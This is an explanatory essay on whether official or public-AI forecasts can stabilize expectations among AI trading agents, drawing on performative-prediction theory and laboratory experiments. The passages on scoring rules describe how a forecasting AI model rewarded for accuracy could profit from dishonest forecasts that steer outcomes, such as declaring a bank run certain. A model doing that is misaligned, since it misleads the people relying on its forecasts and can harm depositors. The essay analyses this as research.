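# Can an authoritative forecaster stabilize expectations in systems of AI agents?

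## What an authoritative forecast is and why AI agents' expectations matter

An authoritative forecaster is a body or public model whose forecasts everyone in a market can see, and everyone knows the others can see them too. A central bank that projects inflation is the familiar example. Its forecasts can change the prices and wages that firms set, and therefore inflation itself, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather.

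Economists have studied for decades how people respond to such forecasts. The audience may come to include AI agents, which are software systems, usually built around a large language model, that form forecasts or take actions without a person approving each step. In a market of AI agents, forecasts from a central bank, a regulator or a trusted public model might keep the agents' expectations close to a sensible value when shocks arrive, which economists call anchoring. They might also lead all the agents into the same mistake. No known experiment has tested this directly. Researchers have tested official forecasts on people and have tested markets of AI agents without an official forecaster, so any answer has to combine those results with theory and the record of real forecasters.

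### Six agents and one share price

Suppose that six AI agents advise six pension funds on a single share. In each round every agent forecasts the share's price in the next round, and a higher forecast leads its fund to buy more. The share pays a dividend of 3 per round on average, and money in the bank earns 5%. The current price is then

p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

A buyer expects to have, one round later, a share worth the forecast price and a dividend of 3. Dividing that total by 1.05 gives the amount that would grow to the same sum in the bank. The rule comes from a laboratory market that Hommes and colleagues ran with human participants in 2008. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues ran it again with language models in *Machine Spirits* (2026).

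The share's fundamental value is the price that its expected future payments justify, discounted at the interest rate. To find it, assume that the price stays constant and that everyone forecasts it correctly, so that p stands on both sides of the rule:

1.05p = p + 3
p = 3 / 0.05 = 60

Suppose that all six agents have drifted up to a forecast of 80. The rule gives a price of 83 / 1.05, or about 79.05. The share costs nearly a third more than it is worth, but each forecast is off by only about 0.95. In the experiment, a perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and the reward fell with the square of the error until it reached zero at an error of 7. An error of 0.95 lowers the reward by about 24 points, so the agents have almost no reason to change their forecasts.

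A regulator now announces that the share is worth 60. If all six agents adopt 60 as their forecast, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60 and the overpricing disappears at once. If only one of them does, the average forecast is still 76.7 and the price about 75.9. If all six keep those forecasts for another round, the agent that followed the regulator misses by almost 16 and earns nothing, while the other five miss by about 4 and earn around 850 points each. So the announcement helps if the agents expect one another to act on it.

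It therefore matters that the forecast is public. Participants in the experiment know the dividend and the interest rate, so in principle each could work out the figure of 60 without a regulator. They do not know the pricing rule, how many others are in the market, or what the others forecast. Telling each participant the figure privately would add little to what they could work out themselves, but a public announcement at least lets each one know what the others have read.

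Even agents that fully knew the rule could not be sure what price to expect, because 60 is only the *constant* price that fits it. A price that starts at 80 and moves to 81, then 82.05, with its distance from 60 growing by 5% each round, also fits the rule, and agents who forecast this path are right every round. Economists call this a rational bubble. Saxena and colleagues explain that the rising price makes up for a dividend that shrinks relative to it, so the share stays as attractive as cash. (In the experiment, a cap of 1,000 on forecasts ends such a path.) Agents that reason perfectly could therefore still be unsure which path the others expect. A published forecast could resolve that uncertainty, even if the forecast were wrong. If the regulator had announced 80 and all six agents had adopted it, the price would have been 79.05, and the agents would have seen hardly any sign of the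 regulator's error in the market.

### Positive and negative feedback

Expectations feedback is the effect of agents' forecasts on the outcome they are forecasting. It is positive in the share market, where the price rises by about 0.95 for every increase of 1 in the average forecast. It is negative on a crowded road, because drivers who expect a jam take another route, which makes the jam smaller than they expected, and drivers who all expect a clear road fill it. Feedback is also negative in many commodity markets, since farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest lowers the price.

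Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback in the laboratory, with human participants. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, sets out their two pricing rules side by side, each with a small random term added:

positive: p = 20/21 × (3 + average forecast)
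negative: p = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

Since 20/21 equals 1/1.05, the positive rule is the same as the share-price rule, except that people forecast the current round's price instead of the next round's. Both rules settle at 60, but a shared forecast of 80 produces a price of 79.05 under the positive rule and 40.95 under the negative one.

Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices converged quickly to the equilibrium value under negative feedback, while large fluctuations were likely under positive feedback. The size of the errors that people see is a likelier explanation for this difference than the arithmetic of the rules alone. If forecasters only repeated the last price, both markets would approach 60 equally slowly, closing about 5% of the gap per round, with prices swinging above and below 60 under negative feedback and moving steadily towards it under positive feedback. Someone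 who forecasts 80 abandons the forecast when the price turns out to be 41, as it would under negative feedback, but keeps it when the price is 79, as it would be under positive feedback.

People in the negative-feedback market found the right price quickly without official help, so a published forecast had less to offer there. A forecast could help more by anchoring expectations in the positive-feedback market, but that is also where a bad forecast is hardest to detect from the prices that follow it. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) and later experiments have begun to examine whether AI agents behave like the human participants in this respect.

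### Herding, similar answers and simultaneous action

Financial authorities worry that AI agents will all do the same thing, which they tend to call herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's planned tests of AI trading will focus on "herding". Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of "herd-like behavior" if traders rely more on AI models. Herding can mean at least three different things here, and a published forecast would not affect them all in the same way.

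Herding in the strict sense means setting aside one's own information to do what others do. An agent is herding if it concludes that a share is overpriced but buys it anyway because others are buying. It must therefore be able to observe the others, or at least the prices that result from their trades.

Agents can also reach similar answers without observing one another. Two copies of the same model that read the same news item may well produce the same forecast. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr also said that traders who use a small group of AI models with overlapping training data could respond alike to new information, and would then be exposed to any flaw the models share. Each agent still uses its own information, but they all have the same information or interpret it the same way.

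Finally, agents can act at the same moment, whatever their reasons. In Barr's example, one customer's agent might move a bank deposit because another bank pays more interest, while another customer's agent might do so because it has detected signs of financial strain. The bank loses both deposits at once and has less time to respond than it would with human customers. Any of the three can contribute to correlated failure, in which many agents are wrong, or act harmfully, at the same time for a shared reason. Herding can lead to correlated failure, but it can also happen without herding.

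A published forecast could reduce herding, since an agent with a public estimate of a share's value has less need to guess it from other agents' trades. The agent might instead set aside its own information in favour of the forecaster's. The forecast would also make the agents' answers more alike through anchoring, which is harmless or harmful depending on the forecast's accuracy. A forecast published at a fixed hour gives every agent a reason to trade at that hour, but a credible statement that a bank is sound could keep agents from withdrawing from it all at once. These are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

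### Who issues the forecast, and what else it might be

A central bank publishes its inflation projection on a known schedule, as a number, a range or a path. It also sets interest rates, which gives it some power to bring about what it projects. Agents might therefore take the projection seriously even if they doubt the bank's skill as a forecaster.

A regulator might publish its risk model, such as a formula that uses a firm's holdings to estimate the losses it could suffer. Any agent can then run the model, and two agents with the same holdings will get the same estimate. If many firms have similar holdings, the model will indicate danger to many of them at the same time.

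The third kind of forecaster, a public AI model that other agents query, fits the definition less well than the other two. An agent may know that most of the others consult the same model, but it sees only the answer to its own question. Because language models' outputs are partly random, two agents that ask the same question can get different numbers. The model would be an authoritative forecaster in the full sense only if its operator posted its answers to standard questions where every agent could read them. The operator would probably also have no interest rate to set and no rules to enforce, so the model's record would be the agents' only reason to follow it.

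All three kinds of forecaster can issue statements that sound like forecasts but aren't. If the regulator in the share market says "The share is worth 60", it is making a claim about fundamental value, which is true whatever the agents do. "The price will be 60" would be a forecast, and a badly wrong one with five of the six agents still at 80. A target can also sound like a forecast, but it is an outcome the issuer wants to bring about, like the Bank of England's 2% for inflation. A central bank can keep its target at 2% while forecasting 4% for next year.

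Promises and instructions differ even more from forecasts. If the regulator had money and promised to buy the share from anyone at 60, the price would stop falling there as long as agents believed the regulator would pay, whether or not they believed any forecast. If the regulator banned trades above 70, the agents' beliefs would hardly matter. A forecast works only through the agents' beliefs. In practice the categories overlap. For instance, an inflation projection usually rests on an assumption about future interest rates, which listeners can mistake for a promise. The difference still matters for weighing evidence, because an experiment in which people moved towards a central bank's target does not show that they would have moved towards its forecast.

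### How far AI agents trade on their own today

As of late 2026, markets in which AI agents set prices among themselves mostly do not exist yet. Conventional trading algorithms have long placed orders without a person approving each one, but they follow rules that programmers wrote. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this "could change quickly". Another official, Barr, said in November that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, as EconoTimes reported.

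The most detailed figures are British. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK finance, published their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these shares of the 105:

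| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support for decisions that people make | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

For sensitive tasks, such as trading or making payments, the share was at most 9%, even counting what firms planned for the coming year. The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the general picture matches what large trading houses do. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times story summarised by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

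The Bank's November assessment was similar. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was more concerned about the trend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that agents have become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and the dynamics among several. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, which places AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers to see how they behave. Breeden said the aim was to find out which features of an agent's design could drive herding.

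The 2% in the survey probably understates how much AI agents' expectations already matter. In the six-agent market, the agents advise pension funds, which do all the trading, but the agents' forecasts still feed back into prices. The 80% of surveyed firms that use agents to support human decisions have a similar arrangement, at least when those decisions are about what to buy or sell. The strength of the feedback then depends on how closely people follow the advice and how many of them receive the same advice.

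## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

If agents act on a published forecast, the forecaster has to predict an outcome that the announcement will change. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. For example, if a ministry forecasts a wheat shortage, farmers plant more wheat and the shortage never comes. The ministry could allow for the farmers' reaction and announce a smaller shortage, but the farmers would react to that figure too.

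### The fixed-point argument

Two papers from 1954 showed that this chain of reactions need not defeat the forecaster. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, modelled a commodity market, while Herbert Simon studied election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, puts the argument in one equation:

p = R(P)

Here P is the published forecast, p is the outcome, and R describes how the outcome depends on the forecast through people's reactions, so p = R(P). A forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of R.

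Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. The candidate loses half a point for every point that a published forecast is above 50%, because some supporters no longer bother to vote. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If the pollster instead publishes 55% to allow for this effect, the candidate gets 57.5%. A published forecast of about 56.7% would match the result.

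A correct forecast exists for many other reaction rules too. A vote share must lie between 0% and 100%, so the result will be at or above a published forecast of 0% and at or below a published forecast of 100%. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, it must equal the forecast at some point in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once. They assumed only that the outcome stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast.

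If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that supporters care only whether their candidate is ahead. If the forecast is 50% or more, enough of them stay at home to leave the candidate with 45%, and if it is lower, they turn out and the candidate gets 55%. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least five points. Votes come in whole numbers, so no election is strictly continuous, as critics have objected, but in a large electorate the steps are so small that a forecast can still be right to within a fraction of a point. Markets of AI agents might be prone to large jumps if many copies of one model sold at the same threshold.

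Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing the whole of R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that each level of belief has its own correct forecast. A central bank that overestimated its own credibility would publish the wrong number even if it understood everything else about the economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

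A forecaster can still be right on average despite a jump by randomising its forecasts. In the second election, a pollster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The results would be 55% and 45% respectively, so both the forecasts and the results would average 50%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always learn from data to make randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. But each of the pollster's forecasts is about five points out, and they give no useful warning of which result is coming. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness and proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of whether they match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes.

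### Two markets that adopt the forecast

Consider two markets in which every agent adopts the published forecast F as its own:

share price = (F + 3) / 1.05
crop price = 100 − 1.5F

The first is the six-agent share market, where the exact answer is 60. The second is a crop market with negative feedback, where setting the price equal to F gives an exact answer of 40.

Now let each forecaster start 10 too high. A forecast of 70 for the share produces a price of 69.5, which looks almost right, while a forecast of 50 for the crop produces a price of 25. Suppose next that both forecasters respond by publishing the latest price as their new forecast:

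| Round | Share forecast | Share price | Crop forecast | Crop price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 62.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 6.3 | 90.6 |

The share forecast improves slowly, and needs about 14 rounds to halve its distance from 60. The crop forecast gets worse each time, and in the fifth round the formula gives a price below zero. The feedback slope, meaning the change in the outcome when the forecast rises by 1, explains both. If F* is the exact answer and s is the slope, then

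outcome − F* = s × (F − F*)

Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the exact answer by the slope, s, which is about 0.95 for the share and −1.5 for the crop. Using the last outcome as the next forecast therefore converges only if s is between −1 and 1. Laboratory inflation projections that followed past inflation in a similar way made inflation less stable. The crop forecaster could do better by moving only part of the way towards the latest price. Moving 40% of the way from 50 to 25 gives 40, the exact answer, but the forecaster would have to know the slope to choose 40%. If the slope is greater than 1, partial steps don't help, because the outcome is on the same side of the exact answer as the forecast but further away.

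The same algebra gives the error that everyone can see:

F − outcome = (1 − s) × (F − F*)

The visible error is two and a half times the forecaster's distance from the exact answer in the crop market, but only one twenty-first of that distance in the share market. A forecaster who misses the share price by 1 is therefore wrong about the share's value by 21. Random events make this mistake even harder to detect. If they move the share price by about 2 in a typical round, and a forecaster publishes 70 every time, an observer would need around 70 rounds to be reasonably sure that the forecasts were too high on average.

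The forecast of 70 is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true, or nearly so, because agents act on it. When positive feedback is strong, a good track record is weak evidence that the forecaster knows the fundamentals, because it may show little more than that agents believed the forecasts. The forecaster's record on dividends would be better evidence, because price forecasts do not change dividends in this market.

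Palacio-Vera comes to a related conclusion with a model in which people choose between two actions and revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one could not be. In that case, lack of credibility is a bigger obstacle for the forecaster than lack of knowledge.

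### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem as performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to predict whether a borrower will default. If the predicted risk is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Banks usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on recent data, much as the crop forecaster reissues the last price.

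Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a forecast. A performatively stable forecast is the best one for the outcomes that followed its publication. A performatively optimal forecast has the smallest expected error once the forecaster accounts for how a different forecast would have changed the outcomes.

In the share market both standards give 60. They come apart when the forecast affects how predictable the outcome is, as in an example that Perdomo and colleagues build around a biased coin. With illustrative numbers, let the probability of heads be 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5:

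- A forecast of 75% is stable. It makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the expected squared error is 0.1875.
- A forecast of 83.3% is optimal. The true probability is then only 76.7%, so the forecast is too high by almost 7 points, but the expected squared error falls to 0.1833.

Exaggerating lowers the forecaster's error because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The exaggerated forecast is "optimal" only in that it minimizes this error. The outcome may not be good for anyone, and the forecast may not even match the coin's actual odds.

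Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with a well-behaved measure of error, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if changing the model shifts the data little enough. When the model is a single number judged by squared error, their condition is the same as for the two markets, a slope between −1 and 1. Under similar assumptions, they also prove that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the model's influence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the stable model as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that the two can be far apart without such assumptions. A trusted forecaster in a market has a lot of influence almost by definition, so it would be unwise to assume that the gap is small.

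### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Statisticians reward forecasters with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting the probabilities it really believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. The coin violates that assumption. Under a rule based on squared error, a forecaster who understood the coin would expect a higher score for reporting 83.3% than for reporting 75%, the only forecast that would be true once published.

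*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, which makes it a fixed point. The paper proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores higher, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If the world's reaction is smooth and chosen at random, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

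To estimate the size of the distortion, they simulated events with five possible outcomes and 1,000 random reaction rules, and 948 of the calculations finished within the time limit. On average, the highest-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was 0.14 or more. The random rules gave the forecaster a good deal of influence, so these figures do not estimate the distortion in any real market.

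Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the best-paid forecast arbitrarily close to honest. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. An expert might gain millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, as in an inflation forecast, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, and the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows with the forecaster's influence.

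Central banks don't pay their forecasters by these formulas, although wanting a reputation for accuracy might have a similar effect. The result applies more directly to a public AI model. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the loss function used to train language models is itself a proper scoring rule with its sign reversed. During training on old text, a model can't influence the events the text describes. But a developer who trained a model on the outcomes that followed its published forecasts could reward it for influencing those outcomes.

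Researchers have proposed several remedies. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses forecasts that apply only under a stated condition. For example, a regulator might publish the probability that a bank will fail if fewer than a tenth of its depositors withdraw their money. Publishing this forecast may change how many depositors withdraw without necessarily changing the bank's chance of failing if few do.

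Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what the forecaster optimises. The developer can treat the outcomes of the last forecast as given, find the forecast that would have fitted them best, publish it and repeat. If this procedure converges, it converges to an honest forecast. Prediction markets, where traders bet on an event and the prices serve as forecasts, also produce a nearly honest forecast if each trader is small, because a small trader gains little by trying to influence the event. These methods remove or reduce the reward for steering the outcome, but they cannot ensure that only one honest forecast exists.

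### When more than one forecast would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability of a run is p, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. The 60% forecast is unstable, however. If a newspaper published 55%, the probability would become about 54%, and if it kept publishing the latest figure, its forecasts would drift down to 10%. If it started at 65%, they would drift up to 90%.

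A newspaper that published a 10% chance of a run and one that published 90% would be equally honest and have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Readers could not tell from the two records which newspaper understood banks better. But depositors would face a run nine times as often under the 90% forecast. When more than one forecast would confirm itself, the forecaster chooses the outcome as well as describing it.

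Rewarding accuracy would lead to a bad choice in this example. The formula implies that the newspaper minimises its expected squared error by declaring a run certain, which makes a run about 95% likely and gives an error of 0.054. Among forecasts that keep a run unlikely, the most accurate is about 3%, but its error is 0.078 because the outcome is less predictable. To prefer the safe outcome, the newspaper would need some standard besides accuracy, such as the depositors' interests. A central bank's or regulator's mandate could provide that standard, but the operator of a public AI model might not have such a mandate.

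### Announcements that contained no information

All of this assumes that people will follow an announcement merely because others might. Economists have tested this assumption using "sunspots", which are announcements that contain no information about the fundamentals. The participants in the experiments below were people, not AI agents.

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, created a market with five buyers and five sellers, each with two units to trade. The goods' value to buyers and cost to sellers depended on the trading price. A high set of values and costs applied if the market price, or the median price if there were several, was 150 or more, and a low set applied otherwise. Either a high or a low price could therefore sustain itself. Before each of ten trading periods, the experimenters flipped a coin in public to decide whether to announce "the forecast is high"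 or "the forecast is low", so everyone knew that the coin had determined the forecast.

In a call market, where traders submit bids and offers simultaneously without seeing the others', the price followed the coin every time. In a double auction, where traders see bids and offers as they arrive, it did so only occasionally. Duffy and Fisher attribute the difference to this flow of information, since some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and in the auction they could try to move the market toward the price they preferred. Traders in the call market also no longer coordinated on the coin when the experimenters announced "sunshine" or "rain" instead of a high or low forecast.

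In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) asked when people would follow a random announcement about a bank. Participants acted as depositors and chose whether to withdraw or wait. Waiting paid more if enough of the others also waited, and the fraction required differed between three versions of the game. Each announcement was a forecast that either at least or at most a certain number of people would withdraw. The experimenters set that number at the point where withdrawing became the better choice, so a depositor who believed the forecast had good reason to act on it.

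Arifovic and Jiang ran six sessions of each version:

| Fraction of depositors who had to wait | Result in six sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Low | All six quickly settled on no run, whatever the announcement |
| Intermediate | Four followed the announcements throughout; two followed them at first and ended in a run |
| High | All six quickly settled on a run, whatever the announcement |

Depositors could in theory have coordinated on the announcements in all three versions, but they did so only in the one where they were unsure what the others would do. *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern. With only six sessions per version, a result of four out of six could owe much to chance, but the contrast with the other twelve sessions, in which the announcements had no lasting effect, is hard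 to dismiss. This contrast implies that a reassuring forecast would be of little use once nearly everyone expected a run, and that a careless one would do most harm while depositors were still undecided. Arifovic and Jiang mention a public letter of June 2008 in which Senator Charles Schumer questioned whether the American bank IndyMac was viable. Some blamed the letter for a panic among the bank's depositors.

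People may even pay for an irrelevant announcement. In *Sunspots in Global Games*, participants deciding whether to join a speculative attack could read one for a fee. Most groups learned to ignore it, but about a third came to coordinate on it. Participants overestimated how many others were following it by about 100% on average, so much of its influence may have come from that mistaken belief.

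An announcement need not be public to coordinate people, according to an experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer. Pairs of participants chose numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more the closer their two numbers were. Without any signal, they quickly settled on 50. When they saw a random public signal of 0 or 100, they followed it. When each participant saw only a private signal, they still followed it as long as the two signals nearly always agreed, although in theory they had no reason to. AI agents that privately asked the same public model for a forecast would also receive answers that nearly always agreed, so they might coordinate on them too. No one appears to have tested this.

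## Which official forecasts anchored expectations in the laboratory

The announcements in the sunspot experiments contained no information. To test whether an official forecast can anchor expectations, economists have also given participants projections based on a model of their laboratory economy. In these learning-to-forecast experiments, the participants, all of them people, earned money for accurate forecasts, and their average or median forecast helped set the next outcome. One kind of projection brought inflation close to the theoretical ideal. Another, meant to be more realistic, made inflation much less stable than it was with no projection.

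### Seven students and a central bank

Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, ran 24 small economies with seven undergraduates in each, 168 in all, at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Each group played two runs of 30 periods. In every period, the students forecast the next period's inflation and output, where output means the gap between what the economy produces and its normal level. A computer treated the median forecast as the expectation of all households and firms, and calculated the current state of the economy from three equations:

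output = E(output) − (interest rate − E(inflation) − demand shock)
inflation = 0.989 × E(inflation) + 0.13 × output
interest rate = 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output

E stands for the median forecast for the next period. People spend more if they expect a strong economy, or if interest rates are low compared with the inflation they expect. Firms raise prices faster if they expect inflation or if demand is strong, and an automated central bank raises the interest rate in response to both. The demand shock is partly random, and 57% of it carries over to the next period.

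Together, the equations imply that inflation rises by about 0.95 points for each extra point in the median inflation forecast, if output forecasts stay the same. The slope is the same as in the six-agent share market, so a shared mistake about inflation is just as hard to notice.

The students knew the equations and the latest shock, so in principle they could have worked out the best forecast themselves. Economists call it the rational-expectations forecast, and it is right on average as long as everyone else uses it too. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen took it as their benchmark and assigned six groups to each of four treatments:

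- No projection.
- An interest-rate projection for the next five periods, which assumed that people have rational expectations.
- A rational projection of output and inflation, which made the same assumption.
- An adaptive projection of output and inflation, which assumed that people give half the weight to the latest outcome and half to a rational forecast.

The table shows how volatile inflation was in the second run, where 1 is the volatility that rational expectations would have produced with the same shocks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the projection had no effect. The last column covers both runs and counts a forecast as a match if it was within five basis points (0.05 percentage points) of the projection.

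| Projection | Inflation volatility | p-value against no projection | Inflation forecasts that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.50 | – | 11% (by coincidence) |
| Interest rate | 1.14 | 0.200 | 13% |
| Rational | 1.04 | 0.055 | 38% |
| Adaptive | 2.37 | 0.004 | 42–45% |

(Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen give both 42% and 45% for the adaptive projection.)

Without a projection, inflation was 50% more volatile than the benchmark, a difference significant at the 5% level. The rational projection removed nearly all of the excess, but the evidence for this improvement is only moderate because the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and the difference was not significant in the first run. In the second run, the improvement was clearer for output (p = 0.010).

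The evidence that the adaptive projection did harm is stronger. The p-value of 0.004 is the lowest the test can give with six economies on each side, and it means every economy with the adaptive projection had more volatile inflation than any economy without a projection. Output was steadier, at 0.88 times the benchmark compared with 1.06, because the central bank raised interest rates sharply in response to inflation, which restrained demand.

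The interest-rate projection moved the economy close to the benchmark under the three calmest sequences of shocks, but it had little effect under two of the three most turbulent ones. To use it, students had to work out what the interest-rate path implied about inflation and output. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen attribute the uneven results to this extra effort, which few students seem to have made.

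Only 38% of inflation forecasts matched the rational projection, but a projection can set the median forecast without a majority matching it. If three of the seven students forecast exactly what the central bank projected, the median equals that projection unless the other four all forecast higher or all forecast lower.

Students did not forecast significantly better when inflation was steadier. Their typical inflation error was about 29 basis points without a projection, and the rational projection changed it by less than 5 basis points. They had little room to improve, because unforeseeable shocks would have caused an average error of about 20 basis points even if everyone had forecast perfectly. With the adaptive projection, the typical error rose significantly, to more than 45 basis points.

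### Why the adaptive projection did harm

The adaptive projection was a sensible idea because earlier experiments had found that people rely on the latest outcome when they forecast. A central bank that assumed that people reason perfectly would therefore often be wrong and might lose credibility.

To see what went wrong, suppose that a demand shock of 100 basis points hits an economy at rest. The forecasting formulas in the paper imply these figures, in basis points:

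| What the median forecaster does | Forecast of next period's inflation | Next period's inflation, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopts the rational projection | 14 | 14 |
| Forecasts from habit | 21 | 42 |
| Copies the adaptive projection | 42 | 55 |

If students forecast from habit, they expect 21, and inflation turns out to be 42. The central bank knows about the habit, so it publishes a forecast of 42, which would be right if the students ignored it. When they copy it instead, their higher forecasts push inflation up to 55. A student who foresees this does best to forecast 55, but if enough students do so, the median forecast rises and pushes inflation above 55.

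The rational projection of 14 poorly describes how students forecast without an official projection, but it is a fixed point because it comes true if they adopt it. The adaptive projection is not a fixed point, because it predicts the behaviour of people who have not seen it.

The students' behavior fits this account. Copying the projection was the most common way of forecasting in the adaptive treatment, and a sizeable minority forecast roughly what was best given that others were copying. After a rise in demand, the minority's forecasts were above the projection, so they raised the median instead of offsetting errors on the other side. The adaptive projection reduced trend-following (forecasting that a recent rise or fall will continue), but it replaced a variety of errors with a shared overreaction.

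More careful reasoning by a few students would not have helped, because a student who forecast 14 while the others were copying the adaptive projection would have lost money. For the same reason, AI agents that predict one another well might amplify a bad forecast instead of correcting it.

A forecast modelled on agents' errors can entrench those errors, and in Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's experiment it seems to have enlarged them. In their simulations, inflation is nearly three times as volatile as the benchmark when agents forecast the way the central bank assumed. In the groups that saw no projection, it was only 1.5 times as volatile. So the central bank probably overestimated the students' errors, then enlarged them by publishing a forecast based on that estimate. A public AI model fitted to the past behaviour of AI agents could enlarge their errors in the same way.

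Assuming that agents are rational is not always a safe alternative. It worked here partly because the experimental economy has a single steady state, to which the rational projection always returns. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the assumption would not have narrowed the three correct forecasts to one.

Students were also less likely to use the adaptive projection after it made a large error, and the same was true of the interest-rate projection. The adaptive projection's average inflation error was 56 basis points, compared with 24 for the rational projection. Use of the rational projection did not fall significantly after errors, and Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen conclude that its credibility "appears to be impervious" to them. That may be too strong, since a small effect would be hard to detect when most of the errors are small. The rational projection's errors also came largely from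 shocks that no one could have predicted, which gave students less reason to stop using it.

### Announcements about interest rates

An earlier experiment was less favourable to interest-rate projections. Kryvtsov and Petersen (2013), in *Expectations and Monetary Policy*, showed participants in Montreal a path for the interest rate over the next nine periods. The standard deviation of inflation was 1.18% in the six sessions with the path and 0.79% in the five without it. Many participants reported that they tried to use the path at first, then ignored it because it did not seem to improve their forecasts. As in the six-agent share market, those who follow a projection do badly if few others follow it.

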